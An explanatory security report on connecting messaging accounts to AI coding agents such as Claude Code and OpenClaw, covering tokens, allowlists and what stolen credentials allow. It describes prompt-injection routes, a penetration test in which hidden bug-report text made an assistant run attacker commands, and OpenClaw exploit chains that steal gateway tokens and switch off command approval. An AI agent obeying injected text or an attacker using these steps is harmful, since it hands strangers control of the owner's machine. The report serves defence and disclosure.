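# Security of connecting a personal messaging account to an AI coding agent through a token-authenticated relay

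## How a chat message reaches a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI model that can read and write files and run commands on a user's computer. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source project OpenClaw. Programmers usually direct these agents from a terminal window, but many people now message them from a phone through Telegram, WhatsApp, WeChat, Discord or iMessage. The bridge is all the software that carries messages between the messaging account and the agent, and access to it depends on secret strings called tokens.

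Connecting a messaging account to a coding agent lets the owner have the agent work on their own machine, with their real files, while they are somewhere else. The same access is dangerous because many people can send text to a messaging account, and the agent connected to it can execute shell commands.

OpenClaw has had the most public scrutiny. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes how the project was released as Clawdbot in November 2025, briefly became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and took its present name on January 29. Between January 31 and April 15, it received 470 security advisories. Just over half concern either the point where messages enter (119) or the network interface of OpenClaw's central server (121), both of which lie on or beside a chat message's route. These counts partly reflect where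 researchers chose to look, but they are a fair reason to examine the route closely.

### From the phone to the bridge

Suppose a laptop's owner sends "run the tests" to a Telegram bot from a train. The message goes first to Telegram's servers, which hold it until the bridge receives it. They hold it for at most 24 hours, according to Telegram Bot SDK's *Webhook & Updates*, documentation for a third-party programming kit.

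The bridge can get the message in two ways, and a bot can use only one of them at a time. In long polling, the bridge repeatedly asks the platform for new messages, and the platform keeps each request open for a while in case one arrives. With a webhook, the bridge's owner gives the platform a web address, and the platform sends each new message there. Telegram's guide for bot developers, *Marvin's Marvellous Guide to All Things Webhook*, explains that the methods differ in which side opens the connection. A polling bot connects out to Telegram, so it works behind any home router. A webhook needs a server that Telegram can reach from outside on port 443, 80, 88 or 8443, with TLS 1.2 or later and a certificate that matches the address.

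For a laptop on a home network, polling is safer than a webhook as well as easier. It leaves nothing open for outsiders to connect to. Anyone who finds a webhook address can send requests to it, so the bridge has to check that each one came from Telegram. Telegram publishes the two ranges of network addresses it sends requests from, so that owners can block all others, but warns that the ranges may change. It advises developers whose polling already works to keep using it.

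With either method, the bridge uses a bearer token to prove to Telegram which bot it represents. A bearer token is a secret string that gives access to anyone who presents it, with no further proof of identity, so a stolen copy works as well as the original. Telegram's bot token is a platform token, meaning one issued by the messaging service. Bridges may also have their own tokens, which the relay checks. The relay is the server or process inside the bridge that accepts a token and passes messages on.

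### Claude Code: a local process and an open session

Anthropic calls its chat feature "channels" and still labels it a research preview, which includes Telegram, Discord and iMessage. A channel is a small server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to AI models. Claude Code starts this server as a subprocess on the same computer and communicates with it over standard input and output, a private pipe between the two programs. For Telegram and Discord, the server polls the platform, so there is "No URL to expose", according to Anthropic's developer reference. The pipe needs no token, and the only token in this design is the platform token that the server presents to Telegram.

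To set this up, the owner creates a bot through BotFather, Telegram's official bot for making bots, and pastes the token it returns into Claude Code. Claude Code saves the token in a file under the owner's home directory. The owner then restarts Claude Code with a flag that names the channel. An installed channel server cannot push messages into the session unless the flag names it.

At this point the bot exists and anyone on Telegram can write to it. Two mechanisms narrow that down. The allowlist is the list of sender identities whose messages may reach the agent; the channel server silently drops everything else. Pairing is the usual way onto the list. The owner writes to the bot from a phone, the bot replies with a one-time code, and the owner approves that code inside the Claude Code session, which adds the phone account's ID to the allowlist. A stranger can get as far as receiving a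 code, but approving it takes access to the agent's side. (How allowlists go wrong is largely a question of what counts as a sender's identity.)

When a message such as "run the tests" arrives, the channel server checks that the sender's ID is on the list of approved senders. It then wraps the text in a tag that records which channel it came from and pushes it into the agent session, the running conversation that holds the model's instructions, its history and the files it has read. The owner already has this session open, so Claude still has the earlier work in its context. If Claude is busy, messages queue, and several that arrive together reach it as a group on its next turn. Messages do not arrive if the session is closed.

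Claude then chooses a tool, a function it can call to take an action such as reading a file, editing it or running a shell command. Listing a directory only reads, so Claude Code does it without asking. A test run executes code, so in manual mode Claude Code would normally open an approval dialog in the terminal and wait. This is awkward for someone on a train unless the channel forwards the request to the chat, which is called permission relay. Once the tests have run, Claude calls the reply tool with the chat's ID and the text to send, and the channel server delivers the message through Telegram. The terminal shows the incoming message and a note that a reply went out, but not the reply itself, so anyone watching the laptop would have to open Telegram to read it.

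The sender check matters so much because of prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in text it should treat only as data. A language model receives its owner's orders and everything else it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable marker to separate them. An attacker therefore only needs a way to get text into that stream, even if the code has no flaw. For this reason, Anthropic describes a channel with no sender check as a prompt injection vector.

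### OpenClaw: one gateway for every platform

OpenClaw puts a server called the gateway between the messaging apps and the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, each host runs a single long-lived gateway that holds all the messaging connections, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage. Clients and nodes connect to the gateway over WebSocket, a two-way network connection, by default at port 18789 on 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to reach itself. Clients, such as the desktop app, the command line and a web control page, can tell the gateway to send a message or start the agent. Nodes are computers and phones that offer the agent their own commands, including camera, screen recording and location commands.

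An instruction such as "Run the tests" takes a longer route when sent by chat, which Suwansathit and colleagues trace through the source code. An adapter for the messaging platform polls for the message or receives it by webhook, checks the sender against that platform's allowlist, works out which session the message belongs to, and adds it to the gateway's queue. The agent runtime adds instruction files, installed skills and earlier conversation, and sends the whole prompt to the model provider. The model returns a tool call. The runtime handles file reads and web fetches itself, but sends shell commands back through the gateway to a separate execution process. That process compares the command with a list of permitted commands, looks up any approval, and runs it either in a Docker container or directly on the host.

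According to *Messages*, OpenClaw's guide to message handling, a message that arrives during a run goes straight into that run by default, so a new text can redirect work already under way. Direct chats also share one main session by default, so when two permitted people each write to the agent privately, their messages end up in the same model context.

A third default separates OpenClaw more sharply from Claude Code: OpenClaw runs commands on the host without an approval prompt. Its *Security trust model* describes this as intentional for a single trusted operator. OpenClaw therefore runs the tests immediately, while Claude Code's manual mode would first ask for approval. The reply goes back to the platform the request came from, and the model can't change that. However, OpenClaw's *Security* notes that an agent with access to the messaging tool can also write to other conversations and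 platforms by default, so a hijacked agent has a ready way to send data out.

Programs connect to the gateway through a different route from chat messages. A program must first send a connection request containing the gateway token or, depending on configuration, a password. Either secret gives its holder control of the agent's gateway. The program must also present a device identity and sign a random challenge. The owner must approve each new device, which then receives its own token, but the gateway can automatically approve direct connections from the same machine. One setting disables the shared token or password, and OpenClaw tells owners not to use that setting on networks they don't trust.

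Claude Code's polling channels leave less to attack than OpenClaw does, because they open no port and stop when the session stops. OpenClaw has to run and listen continuously, though only to its own machine, because it is designed to serve many platforms and devices from one place. Not every Claude Code channel has this advantage, since a channel can also be a webhook receiver. In Anthropic's worked example, a small server listens on local port 8788 and passes whatever reaches it to the model. The first version of that example doesn't check the sender, but the walkthrough adds a check later.

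### Three ways to attach an account

The route described so far starts with a Telegram bot, which has an account separate from its owner's. This is the most contained arrangement. The bot receives what people send to it, and Telegram's default privacy mode limits which group messages it receives. Its token gives access to the bot but not to the owner's private chats. WeChat's iLink protocol also issues a token for a program to use. OpenClaw's setup guide *Telegram* notes that only one program can poll with a given token at a time, so persistent conflict errors reveal that another program is using it. This is usually a forgotten second installation.

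In OpenClaw, the gateway joins a WhatsApp account as a linked device, as WhatsApp Web does, after the owner scans a QR code with the phone. It then stores a linked-device session, the keys that let a program act as an extra device on a personal account. OpenClaw's *WhatsApp* allows for a separate number but also supports the owner's personal one, in which case the agent uses the same account that friends and family write to. Their messages also reach the gateway, and only the gateway's policy keeps them from the agent. With pairing switched on, a friend who wrote to that number would get a pairing code back. For personal numbers, the setup program instead sets a fixed allowlist containing the owner's number, and the owner instructs the agent by messaging themselves.

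iMessage requires no bot and has no token to steal. A local program, imsg, reads the database where the Mac's Messages app stores conversations. The gateway starts imsg as a subprocess, with no separate port, much as Claude Code starts a channel. Access depends instead on macOS permissions. OpenClaw requires Full Disk Access to read the database and Automation permission to send messages. Full Disk Access covers far more of the disk than the Messages folder. Claude Code's iMessage channel reads the same database to find the owner's addresses and lets messages from those addresses through without pairing.

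Basic texting needs nothing beyond that. For reactions, edits and threaded replies, the owner must switch off System Integrity Protection, which stops programs from tampering with macOS, so that imsg can inject code into Messages. An earlier version of the instructions described this as a real security tradeoff and not a default. As of November 2026, OpenClaw's *iMessage* page strongly encourages the mode that requires turning the protection off. Basic mode seems the better choice on a Mac that holds anything else of value.

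### Four attackers

The parts of the route fail in different ways, depending on who is pushing on them.

The token holder has a copy of a bearer token or of a linked-device session. The access this gives depends on the token. A gateway token gives broad access, because OpenClaw treats an authenticated caller as a trusted operator of the whole gateway and treats commands on paired nodes as that operator's legitimate actions.

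The caller is a program or web page that can reach the relay. If the relay listens only on 127.0.0.1, other machines can't connect to it, but programs on the same machine still can. These include the owner's browser, which runs code from whatever page is open. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the firm Oasis Security that a malicious page could take over a locally running OpenClaw agent during ordinary browsing, with no plugin and no action by the user. Container installations are more exposed because they listen beyond the local machine by default.

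If the owner has set OpenClaw's Telegram policy to "open" and allowed all senders, a stranger with only a messaging account can command the bot after finding or guessing its username. OpenClaw's developers describe most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." By default, an unknown sender on most platforms gets a pairing code, and groups need an entry on an allowlist, so a stranger must get onto the list or impersonate someone who is on it. A permitted sender who turns hostile is harder to stop, and OpenClaw does not try to. Everyone who can message an agent can direct its use of tools, and the developers tell people who do not trust each other to run separate gateways.

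An outsider's text can reach the agent through a conversation that the owner permits, even if the outsider never writes to the agent. When the owner replies to someone's WhatsApp message and the reply goes to the agent, OpenClaw attaches the quoted message. When somebody mentions the agent in a group, the agent receives up to 50 earlier messages as background. A web page or document that the owner asks the agent to summarise can also contain an outsider's text.

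Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, tested this pattern against a commercial assistant that repairs bugs reported on the code-hosting site GitHub. Their attacker could only view code and open a bug report. When the repository's owner tagged the report for the assistant, a routine step, the assistant read instructions that GitHub's formatting had hidden from the owner. The researchers were able to run their own commands on the machine that hosted the assistant. The test did not involve a chat platform, but someone who forwards a chat message to a coding agent can also pass on instructions they haven't seen.

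Token and sender checks do not catch the outsider, because the token is valid and the sender is the owner. OpenClaw marks quoted and historical text as untrusted when it builds the prompt, but the model can still follow instructions in that text. The project also closes reports of prompt injection unless the injection gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. Its developers advise users to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and to "assume the model can be manipulated".

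## What an access token lets its holder do

Access tokens differ greatly in what they let a thief do. A Telegram bot token and an OpenClaw gateway token are both strings of characters in a file on the owner's computer, but the Telegram token lets a thief read messages sent to a bot, while the OpenClaw token lets the thief run the agent. WeChat is a good first case because Tencent, which owns WeChat, has published the code of its own bridge to OpenClaw, so outsiders can follow every step at which a secret is transferred.

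### WeChat's iLink token, step by step

On March 22, 2026, Tencent began testing ClawBot, a WeChat feature that links a personal account to OpenClaw. A plugin on the owner's computer makes this link by calling iLink, Tencent's web interface for bots. Several independent programs now call the same interface.

To log in, the plugin requests a QR code and receives an image and a key that identifies the login attempt. The owner scans the code with WeChat and confirms on the phone while the plugin repeatedly checks the key's status with Tencent's server. After the confirmation, the server returns a secret called the bot_token, along with the bot's ID and the ID of the WeChat account that scanned the code. These details come from Alibaba Cloud's *腾讯微信OpenClaw插件API通信过程剖析与Python原生代码复刻原理*, a Chinese-language walkthrough of the plugin's source code that rebuilds the protocol in Python.

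The program does not have to identify itself in any other way. Tencent's *WeChat ClawBot Integration Guide*, written for users of its WorkBuddy agent, says that linking needs no app ID or app secret. In the rebuilt login, the status request contains only the QR key and a version number. Anyone else who had the key at the right moment could apparently send the same request and receive the same token, unless Tencent's servers make a check that the client code does not show. The QR code is therefore worth guarding while it is valid. ClawHub's *微信 ClawBot 插件安装*, a directory listing for an add-on that automates the setup, includes a warning that the add-on sends login QR data to an outside website.

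From then on, every request includes an "Authorization: Bearer" header (a line of metadata) containing the token. The protocol description in Tencent's *openclaw weixin* lists another header, X-WECHAT-UIN, but its value is a random number generated by the client, so it doesn't identify the device. A later version of that description, mirrored on GitLink, adds an optional name for the calling agent and states that this is not a credential. Nothing in the published protocol prevents a copied bot_token from working on any other computer. The Python client in the Alibaba Cloud article, about 120 lines long, uses the token without OpenClaw installed.

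The bridge reads messages by long-polling a call named getupdates, and each request can last up to 35 seconds. Each response includes a cursor, which the bridge sends with its next request so that it gets only newer messages. The protocol lets a first request leave the cursor blank, so a thief with a stolen token doesn't need one. The response contains the message text, the sender's ID, any message the sender quoted, and the keys for decrypting attached pictures and files.

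The thief may also see the agent's answers. iLink Hub's *ilink-hub 0.2.8* documents an open-source relay that shares one WeChat bot among several agents. One of the relay's features depends on iLink repeating the bot's own messages in the stream of updates, though its developer notes that some accounts may never get these repeats. Tencent's list of calls includes none for fetching old conversations. Some of that history is on the owner's disk, where the newer plugin keeps message text for 30 days by default so that it can restore a message when someone quotes it.

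iLink Hub exists because of the one-poller rule. According to its developer, iLink lets only one process call getupdates at a time, and programs that share a token "all fight for the same connection, and only one wins." A thief who holds the connection for long will probably leave the owner's agent silent, and the owner may notice. The rule does not favour the rightful owner, though. Each program also keeps its own bookmark, so a thief who polled briefly and let go might cause no more than a delay. The agent program Hermes has a lock of its own, described in Nous Research's *Weixin (WeChat)*: it refuses to start if another copy is already using the token. That lock covers only the local computer, so it does nothing about a thief elsewhere.

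Sending a message requires a second secret besides the bot_token. The sendmessage call needs the recipient's ID and a context_token, which Tencent attaches to each incoming message and which belongs to one conversation. When the Alibaba Cloud article's author left out the context_token, the server returned a success code but the message never arrived. A thief with only the bot_token therefore has to wait for somebody to write to the bot. A thief who copied the bridge's whole folder may not have to wait, because bridges save context tokens to disk so they can still reply after a restart. Hermes keeps them in the same folder as the login credentials. ClawHub's *openclaw-wechat*, the page for a community version of the plugin, tells users to treat both the tokens and the credentials as sensitive and not to share the files.

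Tencent also limits what a valid context_token can do. WeiLink's *Tips & Gotchas*, notes by the developers of another iLink client, gives these limits:

- The bot cannot start a conversation, and the platform silently discards its messages to anyone who has not written in the past 24 hours.
- Each context_token allows at most ten outgoing messages. A new message from the user brings a fresh token and resets the count.
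- A text may be at most 16 KiB long, which is a little under 5,500 Chinese characters.

The Alibaba Cloud article disputes the second limit and describes the context_token as reusable indefinitely. It relies on a test in which ten messages in a row all arrived, but WeiLink also allows ten, so the test never exceeded the limit. WeiLink's account is more convincing because it also names the error code that the server returns at the limit.

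These limits make a stolen iLink token poorly suited to spam. They protect the owner much less, because the owner writes to the bot often and each message supplies a fresh context token. Ten messages are also enough for fraud. A thief posing as the bot can claim that the tests have passed or ask the owner for a password, and these messages appear in the same chat as the agent's real answers.

### A separate bot or the owner's own account

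Developers describe the identity behind this token differently. lib-x, which develops the Go programming kit *ilink*, describes iLink as a way to receive and send WeChat messages "from a personal account." Nous Research tells its users that the QR login gives them a separate bot identity, with an address ending in @im.bot, and that mentioning the personal account in a group does not mention the bot.

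Tencent's own material supports Nous Research. The credential's fixed label is "ilink_bot_token", the message format distinguishes user messages from bot messages, and the login returns separate IDs for the bot and for the person who scanned the code. Tencent lists five calls: receiving messages, sending them, uploading files, fetching settings and showing a typing indicator. None of them opens the owner's contacts, payments or chats with friends, so a copied iLink token does not let its holder write to the owner's family as the owner. The bot is *attached* to a personal account, which is probably what lib-x's phrase reflects. Ecosyste.ms' *wechat clawbot*, the listing of a WeChat bridge that works with Claude Code, describes the attachment as one to one.

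The attachment does matter for bans, because a penalty could fall on the personal account. Weixin is WeChat's Chinese name, and Tencent's *Standards of Weixin Account Usage* (2024) forbid using the service through third-party software that Tencent has not authorised. Penalties range from restricted features to a blocked account. Earlier WeChat bots imitated the iPad app or injected code into the desktop program. Java Architecture Diary's *How to Build a Personal WeChat Bot with iLink* says those methods breach the service agreement and carry a high risk of a ban, and it describes iLink as the legal replacement. IT Services Circle's *Connect OpenClaw AI Bot to WeChat Using the New ClawBot Plugin* likewise says the official plugin does not put users' accounts at risk.

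This seems right for the plugin itself, since Tencent can hardly count its own software as unauthorised. It is less clear for independent clients such as Hermes, WeiLink and iLink Hub. Tencent published the protocol for developers who want to connect the plugin to their own backends. That covers building the server side, but does not obviously authorise other people's clients to call Tencent's servers. lib-x fairly describes the interface as "official, legally-backed", but this has not been shown to hold for every program that uses it. None of these writers reports a ban for using iLink, so the risk so far comes from the wording of the rules.

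Tencent can also act against a user of the official plugin. According to the summary of the ClawBot terms in *WeChat Integration OpenClaw* (Shouyi, 2026), written three days after the launch, Tencent checks the content that passes through, may block it, can restrict the feature in serious cases, and may change or end the service at any time. It does not keep the conversations, but it logs network addresses, device information and operations. Tencent's general software agreement makes users legally responsible for whatever happens under their account, presumably including what their agent writes. Shouyi advises creating a new WeChat account for the bot, because trouble on the main one could affect WeChat Pay and the owner's contacts. That seems sensible for anyone who depends on WeChat for payments.

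Connecting OpenClaw to WhatsApp risks a ban on the linked number, which may be the owner's own. OpenClaw connects through Baileys, an unofficial library that imitates WhatsApp Web, and WhatsApp's terms do not allow unauthorised clients.

### Reading a bot's messages and giving the agent orders

Someone who steals a WeChat or Telegram bot token can intercept an instruction such as "run the tests" and send back a false answer, but can't give the agent instructions. The token lets its holder act as the bot, while the agent takes instructions from the owner. To forge an instruction over WeChat, a thief would have to make Tencent deliver a message with the owner's ID as its sender. The sendmessage call offers no way to do that. The plugin leaves the sender field empty and marks the message as coming from a bot, and the message goes to somebody's phone, not to the queue the agent reads. Telegram's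 design has the same effect.

Telegram's token is still the more useful of the two to a thief. The thief can message anyone who has started a chat with the bot, even if that person hasn't written recently. The thief can also set a webhook, which makes Telegram send every new message to the thief's server and stops the owner's polling from working.

An agent joins iLink Hub, a relay between WeChat and the agent, by changing two settings, the web address it polls and the token it presents. It then treats whatever that address returns as messages from WeChat, so whoever controls the address can forge orders from the owner without a WeChat token. Anyone who can send messages to a webhook that doesn't check their source can do the same.

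A relay's own tokens, which the table below calls bridge API tokens, vary with the software. One WhatsApp bridge had none at first and added one later. iLink Hub gives each agent a "virtual token". Anyone with a copy can collect and answer the messages meant for that agent, so this token too belongs to the bot's side. A separate admin token lets its holder register new agents. The owner picks the active agent with a command in WeChat, but when none is selected, the hub sends each message to every agent, including any an intruder has added.

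Unlike the other messaging credentials, a WhatsApp linked-device session can belong to the owner's personal account. A thief who copies it can write as the owner to every contact and group. Any agent that has the owner's number on its allowlist would treat such a message as a real order. The gateway from which the session was stolen is less certain to act on the message, because WhatsApp counts both copies as one device, and a device does not normally receive the messages it has sent.

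| Credential | Read messages? | Send messages, and as whom? | Command the agent directly? | How the owner revokes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeChat iLink token | New messages to the bot, while no other program is polling | As the bot, to people who wrote to it in the past 24 hours | No | Tencent's protocol lists no call for this; a session that expires needs a new QR login |
| Telegram bot token | New messages to the bot, and uncollected ones up to 24 hours old | As the bot, to anyone who has started a chat with it and to its groups | No | Ask BotFather for a new token, which cancels the old one |
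| WhatsApp linked-device session | The account's incoming messages, and any history stored with the session | As the account, which may be the owner's own | Not by design, but can impersonate the owner to agents that trust the number | Remove the device in WhatsApp on the phone |
| Bridge API token (iLink Hub's virtual token) | Messages that the hub routes to that agent | As the bot, through the hub | No | Delete the agent's entry in the hub and register it again |
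| OpenClaw gateway token | Conversations on every connected platform | As any connected account | Yes | Set a new token, and remove any device that the intruder has paired |

iLink is weakest in the last column, which matters most in the hour after a token is stolen. An owner who suspects that someone has copied the token can log in again, but Tencent does not specify in its description whether a new login cancels the old token.

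### Why a gateway token counts as the owner

The gateway token lets its holder connect to the agent without going through the sender check, so they don't need to be on the allowlist or impersonate someone who is. They can start the agent with their own instructions, and on OpenClaw's default settings it runs shell commands without asking anyone for approval.

OpenClaw's developers treat anyone who authenticates as the gateway's trusted operator, so they intend token holders to be able to run commands. A way to run commands without the token is a vulnerability.

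Such a blunt rule makes practical sense because an agent with a shell normally has the same rights on the computer as the person who started it. If OpenClaw issued a weaker token that only allowed its holder to ask the agent questions, the holder could ask it to print the file that contains the gateway token. The weaker token would therefore give about as much access as the full one, unless something confined the agent itself.

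The argument is weaker for programs that never need to talk to the agent. A wall display that shows whether the agent is busy, for example, doesn't need to run commands. The token OpenClaw issues to an approved device carries a role and a set of permissions, so the owner can limit the device to reading. This limit works as long as the device cannot send the agent a message.

Device approval also hinders a thief who has copied only the gateway token and connects from a new computer. Automatic approval weakens this protection on the owner's own machine, where a malicious program that has read the token may get in unnoticed. OpenClaw also has web endpoints that accept the shared token as an ordinary bearer token, with no device signature. An owner who finds that the gateway token has leaked should assume that the thief could use it.

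### Making a copied token less useful

RFC 6750 (2012) is the internet standard for bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. It was written for OAuth, the system behind most "log in with" buttons, and recommends that tokens expire within an hour and stay out of page addresses. Most chat bridges follow neither recommendation. A Telegram bot token works until its owner replaces it, and Telegram's interface puts it in the web address of every request.

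**Expiry** limits how long a stolen copy works. When an iLink session expires, the server returns error -14 and the owner has to scan a new code, but Tencent's protocol description gives no session lifetime. The Alibaba Cloud article reports that a token still worked after several days and that the upper limit was unknown. WhatsApp logs linked devices out after the phone has gone unused for about two weeks, so this limit doesn't protect an owner who uses the phone every day. The 24-hour window on iLink's context tokens is the shortest limit here, but it covers only sending. According to WeiLink, an old context_token keeps working within that window even after the user's next message has brought a new one.

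iLink's tokens are narrow in scope, which limits what someone with a copy can do. The bot_token works for only one bot, and Chat SDK, a kit for building bots, describes iLink bots as one-to-one only. The context_token further limits sending to a single conversation. iLink Hub keeps the real context tokens and gives agents substitutes. A thief who breaks into one agent's computer gets a virtual token that works only at the hub, and the owner can cancel it without logging in to WeChat again.

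**Rotation** means replacing a token on a schedule, even if nobody suspects a theft. It cuts off a thief whom the owner never noticed, though the thief can use the token until then. iLink Hub's developer recommends it for virtual tokens. The hub stores those only as hashes (one-way fingerprints), so someone who copies its database cannot recover them. The hub has to present the real bot_token to Tencent, so it encrypts that token instead of hashing it. The owner supplies the master key in an environment variable, a setting passed to the program when it starts. Someone who gets both the database and the key can decrypt the bot_token.

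Of these measures, only **binding the token to a key** can make a copied token useless from the start. The program creates a public-private key pair, and the server ties the token to the public key. There are two standard ways to do this.

The first is DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", defined in RFC 9449 (2023). When the program requests a token, it signs a statement with its private key, and the server records a fingerprint of the matching public key with the token. Each later request carries the token and a newly signed statement. The statement contains the request's web address and type, the time, a one-off ID and a hash of the token. The server checks the signature and compares the key with the recorded fingerprint. Someone who has only the token cannot produce the signature, and the server will reject a statement copied from one request if it is sent to a different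 address.

The second way is mutual TLS, which RFC 8705 (2020) applies to tokens. In an ordinary encrypted web connection, only the server proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, the program also presents a certificate and proves during connection setup that it holds the matching private key. The token is tied to a hash of that certificate, so the server rejects the token on a connection made with any other certificate. The program doesn't have to sign each request, but every program needs a certificate, and any proxy that handles encryption in front of the server has to pass the certificate details along.

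Neither method helps if the thief takes the private key together with the token. WhatsApp's linked-device session, for example, already relies on keys, but the bridge stores them in ordinary files, so anyone who copies the files can impersonate the linked device. Keys are better protected in a security chip that prevents them from being exported, but malware on the owner's computer can still use the chip to produce signatures while the malware remains there.

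The published protocols for iLink and Telegram's bot interface do not support DPoP or mutual TLS. Bridge owners cannot add either one, because the platform's servers would have to do the checking. iLink Hub also uses plain bearer tokens. OpenClaw comes closest with its signed device challenge, which follows the same idea without using either standard, but the challenge applies only to programs that connect over WebSocket.

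Owners have more control over a relay they run themselves. iLink Hub's developer recommends putting a web server such as Nginx in front of it to encrypt connections, and Nginx can also require a certificate from each client. A stolen virtual token would then not work unless the thief also had a certificate. Agents would need a way to present their certificates, perhaps through a small local proxy, so connecting one would no longer be as simple as changing two settings.

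## How tokens leak

### A link that gave away the gateway token

In January 2026, an attacker could steal an OpenClaw gateway token by persuading its owner to open a link. The flaw, CVE-2026-25253, has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

The fault was in OpenClaw's control page, the web page an owner uses to manage the gateway. After the owner logs in, the page keeps the gateway token in the browser's local storage, where scripts on the page can read it. *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), by depthfirst, one of the security firms that found the flaw, traces the token through the code. (RCE, or remote code execution, means running commands on someone else's computer.) The page accepted a gateway address from the end of its own web address and saved it without checking it. As soon as the page loaded, it connected to that gateway and sent the stored token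 as part of connecting. Each step is harmless alone, but together they sent the token to an attacker if the owner opened a link to their own control page that named the attacker's server as the gateway.

Most owners run the gateway so that it listens only on 127.0.0.1, but this did not prevent the leak, because the owner's browser opened a connection out to the attacker's server. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), a database copy of OpenClaw's own advisory, includes local-only gateways among those affected. The attack only required that someone had logged in to the control page in that browser.

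To use the token, the attacker still had to reach the gateway, which was possible through the owner's browser. Browsers normally stop a page on one website from reading another site's data, but they don't apply this rule to WebSocket connections. The browser sends an Origin header naming the site the page came from, and the server has to refuse connections from sites it doesn't know. OpenClaw's gateway did not check this header, so a script on the attacker's page, running in the owner's browser, could connect to port 18789 on the owner's computer and present the stolen token.

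The gateway's device check did not stop attackers either. *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026) describes a second working attack, built at the security firm Ethiack, in which the attacker's script produced the required signature itself. The gateway probably let the script through because it automatically approved devices on the same machine, and the script ran in the owner's browser.

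The token carried permission to administer the gateway and change its approval rules. depthfirst's script used these permissions to turn off the prompts that ask the owner to approve dangerous commands. It then changed a setting so that commands ran directly on the computer instead of in a container, and told the gateway to run one. The script didn't need to exploit a flaw in the container because the token let it change this setting. depthfirst described the approval prompts as OpenClaw's default at the time. The current default has no prompts, so an attacker with a token could now skip the step of turning them off. Ethiack's script just sent the agent a message asking it to run commands.

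Ethiack's automated testing agent took about an hour and forty minutes to find the flaw. The firm reported it on January 26, and OpenClaw's developers added a fix to the main code two days later. Version 2026.1.29 asks the owner to confirm any new gateway address before the control page connects to it. This stops the token from leaking silently, but an owner who confirms the address without checking it will still send the token.

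The version did not fix the missing Origin check, according to the patch analysis in SonicWall's *From Token Theft to Full System Takeover*. Later versions reject a connection if the Origin header is missing or invalid. They accept it if the page comes from the gateway's own host, if both the page and the request are local, or if the owner has listed the site. Until an owner installed one of those versions, an attacker who had obtained the token another way could probably still have used it through the owner's browser.

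There is no good count of how many people lost tokens this way. depthfirst and Ethiack found the flaw separately, so others could have found it too. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, noted on February 3 that a working demonstration existed, but recorded no attacks. GCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) includes a statistical forecast from October of a 24% chance of exploitation attempts within 30 days, higher than for about 98% of catalogued flaws. Upgrading does not cancel a token that has already leaked, so depthfirst advises anyone who suspects a leak to replace the token as well.

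### Tokens in web addresses

A Telegram bot's token is part of the web address of every request, and programs routinely include that address in the error message when a request fails, so the token can easily end up in logs. Before version 2026.2.15, OpenClaw logged these messages without removing the token (CVE-2026-27003). The advisory in OSV's *GHSA-chf7-jq6g-qrwv* (2026) also mentions crash reports, the output of automated build systems, and the diagnostic files that users send to support staff. The token can therefore leak without an intruder, for example if an owner whose bot has stopped working pastes the error into a public bug report. Anyone who reads the report could then control the bot.

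The fix masked the token in those messages, but the token soon appeared in others. When OpenClaw failed to download a photo or file sent to the bot, a different part of the program put the full Telegram address, including the token, into its error text. The developers fixed this in version 2026.3.13, and OSV's *CVE-2026-32982* (2026) records it as a separate flaw.

Scorers rated the earlier flaw 6.9 and the later one 8.7, although both put the same token in the same sort of place. The main difference is that they assumed an attacker with access to the computer for the earlier flaw and an attacker on the network for the later one. The lower score seems right for a laptop whose logs never leave it, but the higher score is closer if the owner forwards logs to an online monitoring service.

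OpenClaw's own Mac app had a similar flaw involving a more powerful secret. When it opened the control page, it added the gateway token and password to the page's address, and the page copied the token into local storage. Browsers keep addresses in their history, so the secret could remain there after the visit. GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* (2026) lists 2026.3.7 as the first fixed version. OpenClaw's developers could remove the token from this address because they control both the app and the page. Telegram's interface requires the token in the address, so there they can only mask the address everywhere it might appear.

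### A gateway token used as a hashing key

CVE-2026-32897 is a subtler leak, and the published accounts disagree about how serious it is. OpenClaw tells the model who its owner is by putting the owner's ID in the system prompt, the standing instructions that go to the model provider with each request. An owner who doesn't want to reveal the ID can have OpenClaw send a hash of it instead. This is a keyed hash, or HMAC, which combines the ID with a secret key to produce a fingerprint:

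fingerprint = HMAC(key, owner ID)

OpenClaw has a separate setting for the key, but if the owner left it empty, OpenClaw used the gateway token instead, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-32897*. The model provider and anyone else who could see the prompts then had a fingerprint made with that token.

An attacker can't reverse an HMAC to get the key, but one who knows the owner's ID can guess tokens, compute the fingerprint for each, and look for a match. The guessing happens on the attacker's computer, so it causes no failed logins at the gateway. At a billion guesses a second, trying ten million common passwords takes a hundredth of a second, while guessing a token with 128 random bits would take more than 10²¹ years on average.

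OpenClaw's developers therefore describe the flaw more accurately than the security firm VulnCheck does. In their advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-v6x2-2qvm-6gv8* (2026), they rate it 2.1 out of 10. They say that it does not directly disclose the token and that the risk is highest for owners with weak tokens. In its entry in GCVE's *CVE-2026-32897* (2026), VulnCheck scores the flaw as high as 6.3 and states that attackers can derive the token, without singling out weak ones. That wording fits a gateway whose owner chose a memorable word as the token, but not one with a long random token.

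Version 2026.2.22 no longer uses the gateway token for hashing and generates a separate key when the owner has not set one. Fingerprints that a provider received earlier still exist, so an owner who had hashing on with a short token should replace the token as well as upgrade.

### Credentials sent to the wrong place

CVE-2026-53827 let the model influence where OpenClaw sent the gateway token. In affected versions, an agent's request to send a chat message could include a gateway address, and OpenClaw forwarded the request to that address along with the gateway's credentials. If hostile text led the model to supply an address, whatever program was listening there could receive the token.

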